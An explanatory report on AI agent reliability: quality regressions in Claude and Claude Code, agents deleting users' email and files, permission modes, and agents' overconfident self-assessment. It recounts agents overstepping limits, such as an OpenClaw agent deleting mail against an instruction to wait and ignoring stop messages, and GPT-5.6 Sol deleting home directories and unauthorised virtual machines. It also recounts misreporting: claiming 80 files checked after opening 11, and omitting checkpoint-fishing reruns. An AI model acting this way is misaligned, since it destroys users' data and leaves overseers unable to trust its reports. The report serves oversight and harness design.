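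The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation would probably go there too. Suppose each request has a 16% chance of being misrouted. If the router chose afresh every time, about 83% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one misrouted message. If every message followed the first, 16% of conversations would be misrouted from start to finish and the rest would be unaffected. This helps explain why some users described a serious decline while others saw nothing wrong.

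The second bug came from a misconfiguration on Google's TPUs, one of the three kinds of AI chips on which Anthropic runs Claude. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear.

The third fault was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the most likely. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens across many chips. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return the wrong list, with the most likely token missing. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault by accident. Engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details,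 such as whether debugging tools were running.

### How long detection took

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared. On 9 September, five weeks after that bug began affecting some users' work, Anthropic published *Model output quality* (2025) on its public status page. The entry gave the dates of two of the bugs and credited detailed community reports with helping to isolate them.

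Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a broken line of code, sees the error and fixes it can still pass a test, although it takes longer.

The small share of affected requests also made the problem hard to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and engineers test it on 1,000 new ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those fail, the score drops by about 0.6 points on average, but chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. A test that goes straight to correctly configured servers can't detect misrouting. Anthropic therefore said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

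It also had trouble using the complaints. Its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change in load balancing.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations and noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against an exact expected result. This is a good point about the third bug, because a test can check that the most probable token is on the list without judging the quality of an answer. However, the fault appeared only with certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, so a test would have had to include those conditions.

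### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude can write out reasoning before it answers or uses a tool, and an effort setting influences how much it writes. More reasoning generally improves the result but takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes, two of which concerned this reasoning.

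| Change | Active | Where the fault lay | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Setting | A dialog, followed later by startup notices and a visible selector |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Harness | None |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Harness | None that Anthropic mentions |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because high effort sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the program announced the change in a dialog and showed the effort level the first few times people opened it. But one user in the same discussion had not known about the change until the quality of the work "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day fixing the problems. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic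 made the setting more prominent. Some may have preferred it, but people who had never chosen an effort level had little reason to look for one. Anthropic restored the old default after more users said they preferred to start with the higher setting.

The second change was supposed to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. By then, the service had discarded its stored copy of the conversation and would have to process everything again, so the harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once to shorten the text. A bug made it delete old reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. For example, it might decide to leave a function alone because another program depends on it, lose that reason, and rewrite the function an hour later. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices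 of tools, and nothing on the screen connected these to the break they had taken.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

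In the third change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. It later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

### What the Laurenzo audit measured

In April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports her conclusion that the tool had stopped thinking deeply. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the developer benvanik (2026), gives the same figures and explains that Claude produced the analysis from his own logs, which cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls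 from 30 January to 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are much better evidence than a feeling that the agent has become lazy. They show a real change in one developer's sessions, but its size is less certain. The 72 unread edits in the first period were 6.2% of the total, which implies only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the later period. Claude had also deleted many of the developer's January logs. In March he went from running one to three sessions at once to ten or more across ten projects, and different work may need different amounts of reading.

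The audit includes counts from a script the developer wrote to catch phrases the agent used to avoid work or stop early. The script caught 173 after 8 March and none before, but he wrote it in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that it was not running yet.

The audit's summary links the decline to an update in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the update changed only the display. The audit's own estimates support him, because most of the fall in reasoning length came before the update. They put the typical length of a piece of reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all of it was hidden. The later estimates are less certain because they rely on a relationship that the developer could check only while the reasoning was visible.

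Anthropic's three changes do not explain the start of the decline either, because it began by mid-February and the first change came on 4 March. Nolan includes the attempt to make Claude more concise among the causes, but Anthropic added that instruction two weeks after the audited sessions ended. Adaptive thinking, which Cherny named in his reply, is a better candidate. It came with the new model Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model determine how much to reason.

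In another discussion, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. That would put part of the fault in the model's behaviour, outside the three causes in Anthropic's account. A display reading "effort: high" could therefore be accurate even on a turn where the model did no visible reasoning.

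Removing the reasoning from the screen still mattered to users, because the default effort fell in the same fortnight. Some people had been reading the reasoning to catch the agent heading in the wrong direction. The text is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, but seeing it get shorter could have been enough to alert them to the drop in effort.

### Why service monitoring misses lost quality

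Companies usually monitor an online service by its failed requests, response times and availability. These measures can miss a poor answer, which may arrive complete, on time and with a success code, just as the Royal Majesty's receiver kept sending well-formed positions. Some of these faults could even have improved the measured response times. Lower effort shortens them, which was the purpose of the change, and so does routing hard questions to a fast model.

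Deleting the reasoning also increased reprocessing, which is routinely measured. Each deletion changed the earlier text, so the service could not reuse its stored copy and had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, which users had reported as a separate problem. Monitoring for a sudden rise in reprocessing after idle periods might have helped engineers find the bug sooner.

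Measuring quality itself requires judging the answers or comparing them with known correct ones, which live requests lack. A company can send test questions through the same route as its customers' requests, but it needs many of them. If the normal score is 80% and each run uses fresh questions, each run needs about 1,400 questions to distinguish a three-point drop from chance with reasonable confidence. Repeating the same questions reduces the number needed but narrows what the test covers. The deletion bug appeared only in long sessions with an hour's break in the middle, which are particularly expensive to test.

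### What complaints can establish

In both 2025 and 2026, users were right that something had gone wrong, and Anthropic credited their reports with helping it find the faults. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A company that can't reproduce a problem has weak grounds for telling users it doesn't exist, especially if its staff use a different version of the product.

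But users' impressions are poor evidence of how large a decline is or what caused it. A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and people who have just read about a decline may blame it for failures they would previously have ignored. Satisfied users also have less reason to post. In the audit's logs after 8 March, estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside American working hours, although many people believed that Claude Code was worst during those hours, when demand was high. The audit still attributes the hourly variation to load, but the hours with the longest reasoning had very few samples. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

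Complaints are more useful when they include details an engineer can check, such as the version, time, setting and a transcript. The audit included a request that Anthropic report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, even if the reasoning itself stayed hidden. Users could then have seen the fall in February without estimating it, and could have found individual turns with no reasoning. To detect that a request had gone to the wrong server, they would also have needed each response to identify the configuration that produced it.

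## AI agents acting outside the permissions their users thought were in force

The faults in GPT-5's router and in Claude Code made the agents' work worse but did not change their permissions. In several other cases from 2026, agents deleted email or files that their users wanted to keep. Whether an agent can do this depends on whether the user's restriction is a setting that the harness enforces or only a written instruction to the model.

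### Enforced settings and written instructions

A sandbox limits the files and network connections that an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI uses a settings file to keep its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox when its staff run it. The file allows two modes, read-only and writing within a chosen workspace. The software blocks any write the model requests outside that workspace, regardless of what the model has read, forgotten or misunderstood.

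"Ask me before you delete anything" is a different kind of restriction. The harness passes this sentence to the model as text in the context window, and it works only while the text is still there and the model follows it. Such instructions are useful because no setting can express "delete the newsletters but keep anything from my landlord". But an agent that obeys an instruction looks just like one restricted by a setting, so the user cannot tell from weeks of good behaviour which kind of restriction is in force.

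### How compaction can drop an instruction

Compaction is a way of freeing space in the context window by replacing older text with a summary. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are typical:

1. A user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. The request takes about 30 tokens.
2. The agent reads the inbox 20 emails at a time. If each batch adds 5,000 tokens, 800 emails fill a window of 200,000 tokens.
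3. The harness has a model summarise the conversation in about 2,000 tokens, or 1% of its length.
4. The summary keeps the task and the progress so far: "The user wants the inbox cleaned up. About 500 old newsletters can go. Next: continue with older mail." It leaves out the request to wait.
5. The agent carries on from the summary, in which deleting the newsletters is the obvious next step.

No setting has changed. The agent could delete email from the start, and only a clause that the summary left out had stopped it. Many summaries presumably keep such clauses, but when one doesn't, it gives the model no sign that anything is missing.

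There is some evidence that compaction affects agents more generally. After complaints that Codex was getting worse, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's team had found no single large cause, but that new features such as compaction had encouraged some changes in behaviour.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described what seems to be a real case on 23 February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a chat app on her phone. She had told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

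The agent began deleting anyway. The chat displayed its commands as they ran, including one labelled "nuclear option" that would trash everything from before 15 February except the messages on a keep list. Yue asked what it was doing at 18:00, told it not to do that at 18:01, told it to stop at 18:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent there by killing all the processes.

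Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the user's entire inbox, but according to Windows Central it deleted hundreds of emails. Windows Central's account fits the screenshot better, since the command shown there spared recent mail and the keep list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them.

Yue blamed compaction. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her diagnosis is plausible and explains why the test gave no warning, since compaction happens only when the context window fills up, but it is still an inference. Yue had also deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive. She wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked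 that part out. The model may also have still had her instruction in its context and acted against it. Settling the matter would require reading the summary that replaced the start of the conversation.

Compaction does not explain why her messages failed to stop the agent either, because she sent them after the deletions had started. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have read them and continued. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" command, which works if the message contains nothing else. If they were right, she twice sent something very close to it. The Aratere's crew similarly did not know about the five-second hold. A harness could accept any short message that begins with "stop" as the command. It would then sometimes halt an agent whose user had written "stop adding emojis",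 but that is a minor drawback when the agent is deleting things.

Whatever the cause, Yue was mistaken about the agent's autonomy before anything went wrong. She believed it could only make suggestions, but its mailbox access had allowed deletion throughout. Read-only access would have prevented the loss under any of these explanations, but the agent could not then have carried out the suggestions she approved. She would have had to do that herself or grant wider access for each batch.

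Afterwards the agent apologised, admitted breaking her instruction, and said it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file that the harness reloads is less likely to be lost in compaction than a chat message. But it is still a written instruction, and it did not remove the agent's ability to delete email.

### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, with Sol as its flagship version. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reviewing the work during a cleanup task reportedly got a folder's location wrong and deleted his home directory. Nolan adds that the agent had been working on its own for more than an hour when Shumer stopped it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting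 Files, Production Data* also covers the developers Bruno Lemos, who lost the contents of a live database, and Kudish, who recovered his data from backups.

Shumer acknowledged that he was using full-access mode, in which Codex can change any file without asking. He therefore seems to have known which mode was active, unlike Yue, but to have misjudged what the agent would do in it. The agent's enforced permissions allowed the deletion, but the deletion was not part of its task.

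Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the team had looked into "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no second agent reviewing risky actions, and that the model had tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory and then deleted the real $HOME by mistake.

The variable $HOME normally holds the location of the user's personal folder. An agent may point it at an empty temporary folder so that a program under test leaves the user's files alone, then delete the folder at $HOME when the test is over. This can go wrong if the new value applies only to the first command. If the deletion runs in a fresh shell, $HOME again refers to the personal folder, and the command erases the user's files. This closely resembles a mode error, except that the agent makes it instead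 of a person.

The explanation fits Shumer's case well, but it doesn't explain what happened to Lemos's database. The evidence in that case is a screenshot of the model's message that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", and a model's account of its own mistake may be wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common the deletions were. Sottiaux wrote that they happened "extremely rarely" but gave no rate, and a few widely shared posts aren't enough to estimate one.

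OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though still at a low absolute rate. The model sometimes assumed that an action was allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. In one internal case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. The user's written permission was clear and still in the conversation, so an agent can exceed written permissions even when compaction has not removed them.

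OpenAI had given earlier models cautious instructions to protect users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without those instructions, and in its tests Sol did this only slightly less well than GPT-5.5. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said after the deletions that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in full-access mode. He promised to update the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's), guide more users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the harness.

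The last of these should be the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory or assumptions. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing the news site The Decoder, reports that by August Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI had closed off one way full-access mode could turn on unintentionally. If that is accurate, some users may have been in full-access mode without choosing it, which would be a more serious problem than Shumer's. Renascence gives no number of people affected.

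Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. After Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, Claude attributed the loss to a deletion command that listed three project folders and then "~/", shorthand for the home directory (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August 2026, another developer lost a 700 GB home directory after Anthropic's safeguards had switched the agent to a weaker model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

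### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both have modes that the harness enforces. Anthropic documents Claude Code's modes, and OpenAI documents Codex's in *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. The table lists the main ones.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user | Who reviews other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: plan | Read files and explore, but not edit the source, with one exception | The user or a classifier |
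| Claude Code: manual | Little beyond reading | The user |
| Claude Code: accept edits | Edit, move and delete files in the working directory | The user |
| Claude Code: auto | Most things that a classifier lets through | The classifier |
| Claude Code: bypass permissions | Almost anything | Nobody, with a few exceptions |
| Codex: ask for approval | Edit files and run routine commands in the workspace | The user |
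| Codex: auto-review | The same | A reviewer agent |
| Codex: full access | Edit any file and use the network | Nobody |

In a terminal, Claude Code shows the mode in words in the status bar, for example "manual mode on", which is much better than a message that scrolls away. In the Codex desktop app and editor extension, the permission control is below the text box, and in a terminal the user types "/permissions". Turning on full access in the desktop app's settings only adds it to the menu and does not change existing chats.

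Claude Code's labels do not always convey what the agent can do. "Accept edits on" also covers the command that deletes files, as long as the files are in the working directory. In most sessions, "plan mode on" means that the harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan. But if the user started a terminal session with bypass permissions available, the harness doesn't block edits, and most commands run during planning without review. The label is the same in both cases, so the display fails Degani and Heymann's test for a user who relies on it.

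Users change modes by pressing Shift+Tab, which steps through the list. During planning, this leaves plan mode, but if the agent has just presented its plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who tries to leave plan mode just after the plan appears therefore authorises the work by accident. Approving a plan also changes the mode, as does answering "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to an ordinary permission prompt.

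An update can also change the mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a preview that developers had to enable with a command. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen something else. The terminal displays a notice once, at the top of the first such session. Someone who learned in spring that Claude Code asks before acting, and who missed the notice, would wrongly believe it still does until they looked at the status bar.

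When auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode. If Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action. Both fallbacks reduce the agent's authority. An overseer who misses one of them may find a stalled job, which is much easier to fix than a deleted directory.

Anthropic warns that when the main agent is in accept edits, auto or bypass mode, all of its sub-agents inherit that mode. A single mode label is therefore accurate for the whole group, but a user who grants bypass for one small job also grants it to every sub-agent the main agent starts. In Shumer's case, a sub-agent reportedly ran the deletion, so it evidently had full access too, although reviewing work rarely requires permission to delete anything.

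Strict modes ask for approval often, which OpenAI found frustrates people and leads them to switch to full access. In its comparison, manual approval would have interrupted users for 720 actions outside the sandbox. With auto-review, the reviewer agent rejected seven of these actions. The working agent then continued in a safer way in four cases and stopped for the user in three. That is far fewer interruptions, and people who face hundreds of prompts may stop reading them anyway. But the figures do not show how many of the other 713 actions a careful person would have refused.

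### Autonomy levels and what users grant in practice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale that could make such modes comparable across products. They define five levels by the user's role:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
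- An approver decides only on risky steps or ones where the agent is stuck.
- An observer watches and can stop the agent, but otherwise has no part in the work.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and defines each level by the user's role. Full access and bypass permissions clearly make the user an observer, and auto mode comes close. Plan mode is closest to the consultant role. Manual mode fits the approver role less well, because its user approves far more than the occasional risky step.

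On this scale, Yue thought she was an approver, but the harness had made her an observer without a stop control that she could find. An agent's level should therefore be based on what the harness enforces, because a level based on the agent's behavior would have been wrong for weeks in her case.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how much autonomy people gave Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January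 2026.

Anthropic took this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, stepping in when needed. That seems right, though part of the increase in interruptions follows almost automatically from approving less, because someone who approves every action can say no at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The most experienced users therefore also depend most on noticing trouble in time and on a stop control that works. Now that auto mode is the default, many new users probably depend on both from the start.

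### When agents misreport what they did

An overseer who steps in only occasionally can most easily learn about the rest of the work by reading the agent's report. Nolan recounts a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported finishing all 80 and supplied a full write-up, but had opened only 11. OpenAI describes Sol updating a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although Sol's own reasoning showed that it had not done this. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had treated routine instructions as permission for something nobody had authorised, and then denied doing it.

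An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. If a compaction summary wrongly records that the agent has checked every file, the agent will repeat the error without knowing it is false. Agents also report some mistakes accurately, as Sol did about the virtual machines, but the overseer can't tell from the wording whether a report is accurate.

The harness can provide independent evidence by recording each tool use. A count of the files opened would have shown the gap between 11 and 80 without anyone having to ask the model. The record also makes the model's explanations more useful, because users can check them. Claude traced the Mac deletion to the stray "~/" by reading the user's log, so the user could find the same line.

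For this to work, the log has to be somewhere the agent can't write, and an agent with full access to the computer may be able to change a log stored there. The log also has to be short enough to read, or come with a summary that software, not the agent, produces from the entries. Even a perfect log would show only that the agent had opened all 80 files, and the user would still have to judge whether it had checked them properly.

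## Whether an AI agent's stated confidence can be relied on

An overseer who has no time to check all of an agent's work can ask the agent how confident it is. If it replies "90%", the number could be about:

- one answer, such as which line of code causes a crash
- the whole task, meaning that the program will work when the agent has finished
- the conditions, meaning that the agent has its usual model and tools and is doing a kind of work it handles well.

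An agent can find the faulty line of code and then break something else while fixing it. It can also keep reporting the same confidence figure after a tool it depends on has failed, much as the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver kept giving positions after it lost the satellite signal.

Researchers have mostly studied stated confidence in single answers and whole tasks. Even for single answers, it can be far from the actual accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol assigned a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right.

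### Scoring a confidence estimate

Expected calibration error measures calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. The Brier score, another common measure, also improves when the stated probabilities better separate successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25.

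Suppose an agent states 80% confidence that it will succeed at each of ten tasks, and it succeeds at five. Each success adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The Brier score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34, which is worse than always answering 50%. The calibration error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30.

| Confidence stated for the same ten tasks | Calibration error | Brier score |
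|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the five successes, 10% for the five failures | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If an agent succeeds at five of ten tasks and gives 50% confidence for each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its overseer can't tell which five to check. An agent that gives 90% for the successes and 10% for the failures is slightly miscalibrated but much more useful, because it discriminates between them. Researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 50% of these pairs right.

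### What agents predicted and what happened

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to about four files. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models research hard questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for a prediction before each of 100 command-line tasks, based only on the task description.

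| Study | Model | When asked | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | After | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Halfway | 77% | 31% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Before | About 86% | 73% |
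| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | Before | About 80% | 42% |

Every prediction in the table is too high. Confidence fell during the programming tasks, but the drop would not have been a useful warning. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate, and it fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

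The studies disagree about how well confidence stated after a task separates successes from failures. In the programming study, confidence was higher for the success in only 51–58% of success–failure pairs, barely better than guessing. In the research study, it was higher in about 85%. This may be because the research agents rated searches they had just carried out, whereas in the programming study a fresh agent rated a finished patch, which can look convincing and still fail. The type of task does not seem to explain the whole gap, because three of the open-weight models reached 79–87% on command-line tasks.

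Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models on 499 programming tasks and, after every tool call, asked the model to predict whether it would succeed. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. On simpler, single-step tasks, newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting success, although the Claude models did improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases.

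Later results are mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and rate their own work from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the share of hidden tests the programs passed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, giving ratings in the mid-90s to several runs that scored below 50%. But Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. The researchers asked the newer models for ratings in a slightly different way, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an overseer who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's ratings would have made Opus 5's ratings less accurate by applying the same correction.

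Such findings also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 recent models, and 44% of the effects had largely disappeared. The self-ratings above do not cover Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested only on how well they manage time. Anyone who displays a confidence figure therefore has to recheck it for each new model.

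### Long tasks and stale estimates

A small error in an agent's confidence about each step becomes a large error over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the agent gives each a 99% chance, the implied chance of completing the task is 61% (0.99⁵⁰). If the real chance for each step is 97%, the agent will complete the task only 22% of the time, which is 39 points lower.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but agents often notice a mistake and fix it. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 97% to 98.5%, and the task succeeds 47% of the time. The agent is still much less reliable than its confidence in each step suggests. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, lists compounding errors and uncertainty from external tools among the reasons methods designed for single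 answers do not carry over to agents.

A confidence estimate made at the start of a task also assumes that the model and tools will stay the same. Suppose an agent states 85% confidence for a research task, then its search tool fails and it continues from memory. The screen may still show 85%, although that figure was for a method the agent no longer uses.

On one set of hard web searches, Li and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence had almost no relation to the outcome until their last change of approach, and became steadily more informative afterwards. In these searches, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% over a series of unproductive searches, then rose to 95% once the agent had found the right person. Agents changed approach less often on command-line tasks, where their confidence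 halfway through was more useful and ranked 66–78% of pairs correctly. The study looked at changes of plan, so applying its results to failed tools and model fallbacks is an inference.

Asking for a confidence estimate again after a fallback may not help either. On one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If a router had switched from GLM-5.2 to Qwen3.5-9B, the stated confidence would have stayed the same while the chance of success fell sharply. Qwen3.5-9B was less wrong on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

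### Final reports that overstate results

Agents also express confidence through what they include in a written report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

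The agents' reports gave a better impression than their transcripts. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance. If a score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above average, even if the method does nothing. Both agents recognized this in their transcripts, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

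Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. This makes them harder to catch than a false claim, since a reader could confirm every sentence and still believe that the method worked. Epoch AI's researchers discovered the reruns because they had the transcripts. An overseer with only the report would have needed at least the number of training runs and each one's score. The experiment covers only two models and one research problem, but there is evidence of omissions in ordinary work too. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents failed to disclose about four in five incomplete reviews.

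### Estimating confidence from outside

The simplest remedy is to correct the agent's estimates using its past results. If tasks rated 80% have succeeded half the time, the display can show 50%. Kaddour and colleagues applied such a correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction keeps tasks in the same order of confidence, so the estimates were no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Most tasks would have received a figure near the agent's average success rate of 35%.

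Training can improve both calibration and discrimination. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of each attempt at simulated household tasks. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not become worse at the tasks. It learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its confidence would be more useful for deciding what to delegate than for noticing that a particular run has gone wrong.

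Other methods use evidence from the run itself. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes a simple model that predicts success from features of the agent's whole run. The model beat existing methods on eight benchmarks. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of small open models. Their method requires no repeated runs, but customers of a closed model cannot see its internal activity, so only the company that runs it could offer such an estimate.

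A separate model can also judge the work, but its estimate depends on how it is prompted. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, its average estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 61% to 47%, compared with an actual success rate of 27%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave the patch 25%. Looking for bugs raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

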